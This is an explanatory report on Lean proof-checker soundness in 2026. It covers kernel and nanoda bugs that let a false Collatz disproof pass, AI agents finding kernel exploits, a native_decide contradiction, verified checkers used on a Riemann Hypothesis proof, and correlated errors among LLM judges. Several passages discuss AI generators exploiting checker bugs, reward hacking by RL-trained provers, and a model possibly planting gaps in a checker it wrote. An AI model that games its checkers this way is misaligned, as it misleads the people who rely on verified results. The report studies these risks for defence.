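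Some types have a parameter that they never use. For example, each value of a type Labelled(α) might contain only a number, so that α serves as a label. When the kernel copied the definition of such a type, the argument supplied for α did not appear in the copy, so the kernel never checked whether it made sense. The repaired kernel checks these arguments before it makes the copy.

Nanoda did check the arguments, but it had a different gap. A projection is an expression that takes one field out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a point. It records the structure's name and the field's position, and a checker has to test that the value belongs to that structure. The older nanoda did not, so an expression could apply the projection for a point's first field to a date.

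Lean's front end would have caught the faulty declaration because it checks the arguments that the kernel skipped. Exploiting the bug therefore required a program that sent the declaration straight to the kernel, which Lean allows. A dishonest author can write such a program, so the front end's check doesn't protect against one. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, meaning that a kernel that followed the rules correctly would have rejected the proof.

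### Two different bugs were enough

In November, Hindustan Times still gave the usual reason for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. Kumar's proof passed both checkers without a shared bug, by using one bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda.

The two bugs were also easier to combine than one might expect. The official kernel never checked the argument, so it could be any expression, including one chosen to exploit nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference warns that the nature of the kernel bug allows it to be combined with other bugs in external checkers. When two checkers are used together, a skipped test in one is therefore more dangerous than a rare miscalculation, because a generator that has found the skipped test only has to satisfy the other checker.

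Lean4lean failed for a simpler reason. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same bug despite being written in a different language. Someone who ran both checkers would have seen both accept the proof because of that bug.

Brossard concludes that checking the proof again with a separate program was not enough in this case. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. The dates partly support him. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so around 21 July. When Kumar published his proof four days later, the newest version of nanoda would have rejected it.

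But updating a checker protects only against bugs that have already been fixed. If someone had published the same proof in mid-July, it would probably have passed the latest versions of all three checkers at the time. Frequent updates also weaken one of the original attractions of a small checker, that a person could read it once and keep using it.

### How deliberate it was

Published accounts differ on who discovered the kernel bug. The Lean Language Reference credits Kumar with discovering it and showing that one proof could exploit both checkers, and Gopinathan with reporting it. Brossard credits Gopinathan with discovering the bug and Kumar with the exploit. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, also names Gopinathan as the finder.

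They also leave it unclear how much of the exploit was Kumar's idea. De Moura writes that the proof "was built" so that the old nanoda accepted the expression the kernel skipped, which could mean built by a person or by a model. A formal-methods researcher who later made a bet about such proofs claims that Kumar found the bug and used it, tongue in cheek, to help launch his company, which uses Candle. If so, the episode was closer to a security audit. If the model was instead asked for a disproof and exploited the bug without being told to, the episode would be an example of a generator getting past its checkers on its own.

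The nanoda bug had become public only days earlier. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available, so several people were finding them at once. If so, keeping bug reports private until users have updated would not have prevented the exploit.

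### The other kernel bugs

Lean's developers had already fixed another soundness bug on 22 July. According to The Lean Language Reference, Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained stray variables, but it did not apply the same test to opaque declarations, whose contents it never unfolds. Only code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code could already get around its checks in cruder ways. Users of Comparator were not affected.

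The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) covers the release of 10 August and lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Invalid proofs that exploit two of the five could survive in an export file, and Comparator could accept them if it used only the official kernel. One of these was the Collatz bug, and the other concerned how the kernel determines whether a type is a proposition.

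That decision matters because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a user could extract a number from a proof, one proof might contain 0 and another 1, and 0 = 1 would follow. To forbid such extraction, the kernel must recognise propositions reliably.

A related mistake appeared in the next release, on 21 August. When the kernel could not finish computing whether something was a proposition, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the expression, and so skipped the safeguard. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof, but that the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug. They had to fix the faulty test in two places because another file contained a copy of it.

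The same release fixed a subtler fault in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. To save time, the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal, and if a equalled b and b equalled c, it concluded that a equalled c. That inference is valid for equality, but the kernel's test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so it could return "no" for a and c at first and "yes" after comparing each of them with b. A carefully built file used this changed result to make the kernel generate a recursion rule that did not fit its own type, which made it possible to prove False.

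Lennon-Bertrand's observation that a wrong "no" can only lead to the rejection of a valid proof therefore holds only if a checker uses the answers just to accept or reject proofs. Lean's kernel also uses them when it constructs rules for each data type. The kernel now checks these rules before using them, so the developers have begun to treat one part of the kernel as a generator and another as its checker.

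Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the fault in the remembered answers after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits. Nanoda rejected both. Selsam also submitted a model's exploit of the bug about propositions.

Two more problems were in software that the kernel depends on. Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free the counter could overflow. An attacker could exploit this to prove False. The official Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. Bugs in that version could give wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version and limits the size of numbers the kernel will handle.

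| Fault | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped arguments in nested types | Had the bug | Did not have it, but an older version had another bug that let the Collatz proof pass | Had the same bug |
| Unfinished test for propositions | Had the bug | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Remembered equalities | Had the bug | Rejected both exploits | No result reported |
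| Overflowing reference counter | Affected | Not affected | Written in Lean, so a different runtime does not protect it |

Of the two separate checkers, Nanoda was the useful one against the remembered equalities, but only lean4lean might have stopped the false proof that exploited the test for propositions. Users therefore can't easily tell in advance which one they could do without.

In a comment that Brossard quotes, De Moura wrote that these bugs are "going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting faults in kernels.

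### Compiled evaluation and a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a contradiction that came from Lean's compiled evaluation, not from a kernel bug. Lean offers compiled evaluation for calculations that would take the kernel too long.

For example, the function `test` from the earlier proof that 83 is prime tries only eight divisors, but for an 18-digit prime it would have to try hundreds of millions. With a command called `native_decide`, the user can have Lean compile the function into machine code and run it, which is much faster. If the program returns true, Lean adds an axiom asserting that result. The kernel does not repeat the calculation, so it would not detect a wrong answer.

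The trusted base then includes the compiler, the runtime, and any code that replaces a function's logical definition when the program runs. Lean's library gives some functions a simple definition for proofs and a faster version for compiled programs. The two must agree on every input, even ones no sensible program would use.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-slicing function whose compiled version did not match its logical definition. When asked for one byte at an enormous position, beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returns an empty slice, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the slice was empty and by compiled evaluation that it was not, and from that contradiction it could prove anything. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last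 Theorem, which Anthropic had recently formalised in 13 million lines. The fake proof fitted in a screenshot, which also showed the editor's blue ticks.

The company had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and made the two versions of the function agree five days after it. Every stable Lean release up to 4.33.1 had the problem.

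The list of axioms exposes this kind of proof because it includes a fourth axiom, with `native_decide` in its name, alongside the three standard ones. Comparator rejects such a proof unless the user has permitted that axiom. In the Collatz case, the list showed nothing unusual, so the audit did not reveal the problem.

Trail of Bits recommends more work on alternative kernels, but another kernel would not make compiled evaluation safer, because it would receive the same axiom and have nothing to check. To remove the compiler from the trusted base, someone has to prove the result in a form the kernel can check, perhaps by having the fast program produce a certificate.

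### Paulson's complaint about large kernels

Paulson drew a different lesson from the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He objects to Lean's design. The fault was in the kernel's machinery for data types, and Isabelle/HOL keeps most of that machinery outside its kernel. He said he was not gloating, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and somebody might find a dreadful one tomorrow.

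HOL Light, which has a similar logic, shows how a system can manage without built-in data types. It constructs the natural numbers in these steps:

1. The axiom of infinity provides a type with a function that never sends two objects to the same place and misses at least one object.
2. Choose a missed object and call it zero. Let the function serve as "add one".
3. Take the smallest set that contains zero and is closed under the function.
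4. Prove that this set is not empty, and define a new type whose members correspond to the members of the set.
5. Prove induction as a theorem. It holds because the set is the smallest of its kind.

Isabelle/HOL constructs lists, trees and nested types in a similar way, though with more work. A program carries out the steps automatically, and the kernel checks each inference. If that program omits a necessary check, a proof fails and the user does not get the new type, whereas the same omission in Lean's kernel led to a proof of False.

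Paulson observes that only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. One likely reason is that these systems store their proofs, and a stored proof that 1000 + 1000 = 2000 is short only if the kernel can compute. That gives their designers an incentive to build recursion into the kernel.

Readers who defended Lean's approach generally said that Lean and Rocq users want the kernel to run programs, so it needs rules for defining recursive functions and a check that those functions terminate. Some users also want a proof to contain a program that people can extract and use. Another reader replied that in practice people write the program as an ordinary function and export it, which Isabelle can also do. A third argued that every proof assistant has to do this reasoning somewhere, whatever that part is called. That argument misses Paulson's point, because a mistake outside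 the kernel can't create a false theorem.

Paulson's preferred design is safer against the kind of bug Kumar's proof exploited, but outsiders have no proof to check unless someone records one. Breitner has been working on a compromise called lean-inductive-models, which translates Lean's data types into simpler ones that a simpler checker could handle. It caught both of OpenAI's exploits of the remembered equalities. If it can be made practical for all of Lean's types, Lean could keep its stored proofs and fast computation while relying much less on the most complicated part of its kernel.

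### A wager on the next false proof

In September the formal-methods researcher who had commented on Kumar's motives bet $256 against a programmer who writes and reviews tools for Mathlib, Lean's main library. The researcher wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine it and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's forum.
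- The proof is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its formal statement is subtly wrong.
- Despite the experts' attention, it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover the flaw.

The loser pays the money to a charity that the winner chooses.

Both expect AI models to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat. The researcher expects a lasting deception mainly because companies are spending heavily on training models to write Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning repeatedly produces models that exploit whatever test decides their reward. He thinks some of the results will be good enough to get past a quick review by experts.

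The programmer thinks people will catch such tricks in time. Lean users can inspect a proof at every stage, from the source text to the exported file, and he expects a trick that survives one inspection to fail another. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty declaration out as ordinary source code produced an error message.

The Collatz case does not clearly favour either of them. About three days passed between Kumar's publication and Gopinathan's diagnosis, but the time counted in the wager depends on experts examining the proof, and the researcher himself says that anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could see the cheat. Kumar had also claimed to refute a conjecture that extensive testing supports, which gave people a reason to look for a trick. A false proof of something most mathematicians believe would arouse less suspicion.

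## The Riemann Hypothesis proof and the question of what was proved (autumn 2026)

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a four-page note in which he said he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a Lean library instead of a paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct, although nobody could have read it in that time.

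Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number s with real part greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Exactly one differentiable function extends this sum to all other complex numbers except 1, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If true, it would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

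According to Alpöge, serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. He chose the general direction, but Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he admits that the proof uses methods he has not mastered. Anthropic's shares began trading that same week (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), which gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious of the timing. The checks depend only on the files Alpöge released, so neither the timing nor his incomplete grasp of the methods affects them.

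### From compilation to the axiom list

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. The joint statement certifies the formal statement and the proof, and adds that the code depends directly only on Mathlib. Sutherland's verification files give more detail. HeadTopics describes a separate set of checks that Sutherland ran.

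Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, which is necessary but not enough, because Lean code can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page for people who think they have a proof, therefore lists two checks, whether the project compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny published a small file that bypasses the kernel to "prove" 2 + 2 = 5. The file compiles without an error, and only a tool that sends the stored proof through a kernel rejects it.

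The verifiers therefore exported the Riemann proof to a file with no executable code and gave it to several checkers. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and third-party programs in other languages. Sutherland's copy of nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Con-leche may have been faster partly because it can spread its work over several processor threads.

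Lean4lean also accepted every file, though five passed only after Sutherland raised its limit on the number of computation steps. Reaching the limit cannot let an invalid proof through. Lean4lean is already known to reject some valid proofs, including seven in the tests of the Lean Kernel Arena.

Sutherland then listed the axioms the proof uses. They are Lean's three standard ones, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so the proof does not assume the Riemann Hypothesis or leave a step unfinished. A comparison feature in con-leche confirmed that the library proves five statements specified in advance, including the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and versions of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann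 hypothesis* (2026).

### A checker that justifies every step

Breitner made con-leche after the false Collatz disproof appeared in July. He was on leave that summer and wanted a checker whose acceptance people could rely on (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Carneiro had been working for years on a correctness proof for lean4lean, and Breitner looked for a faster route.

His first attempt was a verifying checker, which proves each of its steps as it runs rather than being proved correct in advance. On 30 July he asked Claude to start from nanoda's code and add a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. The program would assign a set [e] to every Lean expression e. Whenever it accepted that e and e′ were equal by computation, it would have to prove in set theory that [e] = [e′], and whenever it accepted that e had type t, it would have to prove that [e] is a member of [t]. If a bug in the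 Lean part led to a wrong step, the set-theory proof of that step would fail.

After a few weeks the program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow, partly because of the bookkeeping and partly because facts about sets imply less than Lean's typing rules do. For example, when simplifying (λx. b) a, the function λx. b applied to a, the checker may already have proved that the set for the whole expression belongs to some larger set. That does not imply that [λx. b] is a function or that [a] is one of its permitted inputs, so the checker had to work out extra types to complete its proofs.

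Breitner gave up on this design but kept part of it as lean-inductive-models, his translator for data types. It can build any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the rules for computing with the new type hold.

### What is proved about con-leche and con-ron

Con-leche is a verified checker, so its correctness proof covers every file it receives. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. As with Harrison's model for HOL Light, it follows that con-leche cannot accept a proof of "false".

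This also limits which axioms con-leche can allow. An ordinary kernel accepts a file that assumes 2 = 5 as an axiom, but such a file has no model. No program can recognise every false axiom, so a checker with this guarantee has to restrict users to axioms already shown to hold in the model.

Anyone who relies on the theorem still assumes the following:

- The set theory behind the model is consistent. The model follows Carneiro's, which needs ordinary set theory plus some infinite sets so large that the ordinary theory cannot prove they exist. Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable.
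- The official Lean kernel, which checked the correctness proof, did not accept an invalid one.
- The formal description of "accepts" and "has a model" means what its readers think.
- The compiler, the runtime and the hardware run con-leche as Lean's logic describes it.

The second assumption looks uncomfortable, because soundness bugs had turned up in the official kernel over the preceding summer and an AI model wrote the proof that the kernel was checking. Other checkers can test this assumption. The Arena's test suite contains a 669-megabyte file named after con-leche, presumably an export of its code and correctness proof, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept the file.

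Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious objection if con-leche were unverified, since Claude might have left a gap in it to use later. But if con-leche's algorithm had such a gap, its correctness theorem would be false, and Claude would also have needed a kernel bug to get the theorem accepted. The shared authorship is therefore mainly a reason to re-check the correctness proof with several kernels and to have people read the theorem.

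Breitner created con-ron to address the last assumption, about the compiler and runtime. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation refines con-leche's algorithm, which means roughly that con-ron accepts nothing the algorithm would reject. De Moura argues that any remaining soundness bug in con-leche is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, including its library for very large numbers, and that the Rust compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. The summer's reference counter overflow was a runtime bug of this kind.

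Con-ron gives little extra protection against a mistake in con-leche's algorithm or in the correctness theorem, because it uses the same algorithm and depends on the same theorem. In the Arena, neither program gives a wrong answer, and both decline the same nine tests. One of the nine is a real library of 863 megabytes, so at present they cannot check everything that Lean users write.

| Checker | Language | What it shares with the others | Time on the Riemann proof |
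|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's runtime; most developers treat its behaviour as the reference | not published |
| Nanoda | Rust | Rust compiler with con-ron | 27 min 42 s |
| Lean4lean | Lean | Design of the official kernel; Lean's compiler and runtime | not published |
| Con-leche | Lean | Algorithm with con-ron; Lean's compiler and runtime | 3 min 15 s |
| Con-ron | Rust | Algorithm with con-leche; Rust compiler with nanoda | not published |

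Mint's summary of the joint statement says con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. That claim is too strong without the list of assumptions, but the theorem does cover Lean's logic as well as the code. Some users had worried that the rules for nested data types might be contradictory. Breitner always thought this fear exaggerated and errors in the code more likely, but a proof that every accepted file has a model addresses both concerns.

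### How the November checks compare with July

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann Hypothesis, so a false proof of it would have raised less suspicion than the Collatz disproof did, which made the checkers more important.

The July proof combined unrelated bugs in two checkers. Adding another unverified checker only gives a generator one more program to get past. But if one checker's algorithm accepts no invalid proofs, bugs in the other checkers are not enough to get an invalid proof accepted by all of them. A cheat would then have to attack something outside the algorithm, such as the compiler, and the same file would also have to get past con-ron.

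Alpöge and Claude could have tested their work against the checkers before releasing it. De Moura's post of 15 October announced that Lean now came with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and that one command, `lake check --paranoid`, would run them all in a sandbox. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory. Alpöge's project still had a month to go, and a generator could use a month's access to nanoda to look for its bugs, though the same month would be of little use against con-leche.

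Breitner doubts that AI models have tried this kind of cheating on their own. He writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. His opinion carries weight because he reviewed the July repair, but he would not have seen an exploit that succeeded.

The checkers' agreement in November strongly supports the proof but is only weak evidence that the checkers themselves work. Every working checker should accept a valid proof, but so would a broken one that accepts everything. The correctness proof and the Arena's invalid examples are better evidence of whether a checker rejects invalid proofs.

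Size may become the next difficulty. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, about three times as many as the Riemann proof, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura wants a more compact export format and checkers that can re-check only what has changed.

### Theorems that look like something else

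Sutherland's runs of the checkers answer the first of Pollack's two questions, whether the files contain a valid derivation. The second is whether the derived statement means what people take it to mean. The way the statement is displayed can mislead readers about this, even when the kernel is correct.

Suppose a proof assistant proves 5 − (3 − 2) = 4, which is true, but its display program leaves out the brackets. The user sees 5 − 3 − 2 = 4, which by convention means (5 − 3) − 2 = 4, or 0 = 4. The kernel has made no mistake, and a second kernel would accept the same proof, but the user believes the system has proved a falsehood.

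Wiedijk called this fault Pollack-inconsistency, after Pollack's warning that people overlook the display software. Roughly, a system is Pollack-inconsistent if it can prove a theorem and then display it as a statement that would be false if typed back in. Wiedijk found examples in several well-known proof assistants. A simple defence is for the program to parse its own output before showing it. In the example, it would parse the output as (5 − 3) − 2, detect that this differs from the formula in memory, and add the missing brackets.

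Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a dishonest author can make a statement display misleadingly. Comparator and similar tools compare the data structures of the two statements instead of their displayed text. Rute proposed in 2025 that a failure in such a tool should be treated as seriously as a kernel bug, even though the tool is not part of the kernel.

A statement displayed exactly as written can also mislead if it uses a familiar word with an unfamiliar definition. Someone might define n to be prime if its only divisors are 1 and n, which sounds right but makes 1 prime, unlike the usual definition. Sonny's seven demonstration files include one in which 1 counts as prime and five that appear to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the misleading files work by changing definitions or types. Lean's own kernel and nanoda correctly accept all three, and only a person who reads the definitions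 will notice the trick.

### Reading Mathlib's definition

For the Riemann Hypothesis, that reading is short. Mathlib's definition is, slightly simplified:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. An auditor would check each part of this statement.

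- The clause with `n` excludes the known zeros. Natural numbers in Lean start from 0, so `n + 1` runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on. Without this clause the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.
- The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because every function in Lean must return something for every input. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one, and the condition makes that value irrelevant.
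- The expression `1 / 2` is a trap in other settings. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so there `1 / 2` equals 0. Here `s.re` is a real number, and Lean therefore reads `1 / 2` as one half.

That leaves `riemannZeta`, whose definition is much longer and uses other functions. The auditor can avoid reading most of it by looking at two theorems in Mathlib. The first is that `riemannZeta s` equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1. The second is that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, so Mathlib's function must be Riemann's.

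Another way to test a definition is to use it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Stoll, describes the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib. The project includes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions and the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made some of the known results impossible to prove. A list of open problems in Lean from the American Institute of Mathematics also uses Mathlib's definition to state the Riemann Hypothesis, with `sorry` in place of a proof.

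Sutherland also checked whether the new proof leads to other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Jeffrey Lagarias found a well-known equivalent that needs no complex numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ ln H.

For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. A reader who doubts Mathlib's zeta function can more easily judge a statement like this one. A separate proof shows that it is equivalent to the statement about the zeta function.

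Lagarias's version of the Riemann Hypothesis also means that a sceptic only has to believe one thing about Lean's logic, that it is consistent. A consistent logic can sometimes prove false statements, but not one of this kind. If the inequality failed for some n, Lean could confirm the failure by calculating both sides precisely enough, and a proof that it holds for every n would then produce a contradiction.

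Other people wrote the definition for their own purposes before Alpöge's project began, so neither he nor Claude could adapt it to suit the proof. The only remaining step was to confirm that the released code used the same definition and did not supply an altered copy of Mathlib. IBTimes Australia reports that two independent tools confirmed both points.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a theorem that had no such reference to compare with. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the forces that act inside atomic nuclei. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that its quantum version exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

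On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and of "completions of the Standard Model" of particle physics. According to the press release, the work included a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which the company called part of the prize problem. The "shepherds", a group of physicists who had taken charge of the result, later released the Lean code for the Yang–Mills proof with a validation and an assessment.

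A critic at Columbia University calls the claims extremely misleading. He objects that the Lean proof establishes only weak existence, not that it is invalid. A proof of this kind constructs a sequence of approximate theories, shows that they stay within certain bounds, and concludes that some selection of them approaches a limit. It may establish very little about the limit itself. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all greater than zero, but their limit is zero. A limit of approximate theories might similarly lack the properties that physicists care about. In the official description of the prize problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten therefore accept such an argument only if other techniques establish the limit's properties, such as the mass gap. The critic says OpenAI has not done this.

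He also found nothing in the release about quantum chromodynamics or the Standard Model. He suspected that the second claim referred to a simplified theory that disagrees with experiment, but he was guessing about unpublished work.

OpenAI's supporters have a partial answer. In its press release, OpenAI called the existence result part of the prize problem and did not claim the mass gap. The physicists had also set up separate categories for pure Yang–Mills theory, quantum chromodynamics and chiral SU(5), each with its own checks and assessments, so the missing proofs may have been planned for later. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about missing material, but it does not justify the claim about the prize. Jaffe and Witten exclude weak existence even as a solution to the existence part, so if the critic has described the theorem correctly, OpenAI has not solved that part either.

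More checkers would not settle this dispute, since both sides can agree that the derivation is valid. Comparator would not help either, because it needs a reference statement, and the prize problem is stated only in prose. Somebody first has to decide which formal properties a quantum Yang–Mills theory must have, and if the company announcing the proof makes that decision, outsiders have to examine every choice. The physicists made this harder by withholding a 1,147-page document that explains the proof. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations.

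A fairer procedure would have people with no stake in the proof write and publish the formal statement before anyone claims to have proved it. This had happened by accident with the Riemann Hypothesis, as part of the ordinary growth of Mathlib.

### The Clay Institute's decision

The Riemann Hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the million dollars for Alpöge's proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance" but told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI. IBTimes Australia reports that any award must wait until formal verification is complete.

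The existing rules require more than verification. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it. A library of 17 million lines would be hard to publish in a journal. General acceptance usually means that specialists have followed the argument, but James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands this one. He said he was "super excited" by the result but a little disappointed that an AI had produced the proof.

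Alpöge has said he wants to simplify the argument and explain it himself, and other researchers are trying to extract a shorter version from the code. The waiting period will start only when a version appears in print, so the institute is unlikely to award the prize before late 2028 unless it changes its rules.

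## Checking AI outputs that come without a proof (2023–2026)

Most of what AI models produce comes without a proof. A model that summarises a contract or answers a medical question gives a kernel nothing to check, so developers often ask another model to judge the answer. This kind of independent checking resembles the de Bruijn criterion to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- The answer comes with a certificate.
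- A fixed rule determines whether to accept the certificate.
- The checker is simpler than the generator.
- The checker does not tend to fail where the generator fails.

The last condition is easier to meet when the others hold, because a short program that applies a fixed rule has few ways to go wrong and little in common with whatever produced the answer.

### Four ways to check an answer

| Case | Certificate | Fixed rule | Simpler checker | Separate failures |
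|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The proof object | Yes, the rules of Lean's logic | Yes | Mostly, though a generator can search for kernel bugs |
| Code with tests | None for inputs the tests do not try | Yes, once somebody has written the tests | Usually | Only if the tests do not repeat the programmer's misunderstanding |
| Answer graded by another language model | Usually none | No | No | Partly |
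| Answer graded by the same model | Usually none | No | No | Hardly |

Suppose a model writes a function to recognise leap years and treats every fourth year as one. The function will pass tests for 2023 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 1900, which was not a leap year because a century year is one only if it is divisible by 400. A test for 1900 written by someone who knew the full rule would expose the mistake. If the same model writes the tests, a test for 1900 will probably list it as a leap year, and the wrong code will pass. Running the tests is simple and follows a fixed rule, but the expected answers can contain the same mistake as the code. Even correct tests show only that the function works for the years tested.

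A model that grades an answer may receive fixed instructions, but how it applies them depends on billions of learned parameters. Pollack's sceptical reader could study a checker's code instead of the proof, but nobody can read a language model that way. The grader is also about as complicated as the generator, and if they are the same model, any falsehood it has learned that affects the answer is likely to affect the grade too.

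### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far different models meet the fourth condition. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

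When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so they may be nearly the same model despite their different names.

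Mistakes that a judge model shares with the model it grades distort the grade. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer right if it matches the judge's own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they agree 60% of the time, so the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the weaker model 72 instead of 60. A stronger model that gets the same 80 right and ten more loses credit for those ten because the judge got them wrong. If it matches the judge on six of the ten questions both get wrong, it scores 86 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found both distortions on the leaderboards.

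Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65.3%, of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

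Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. This evidence does not establish that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to others without making it worse.

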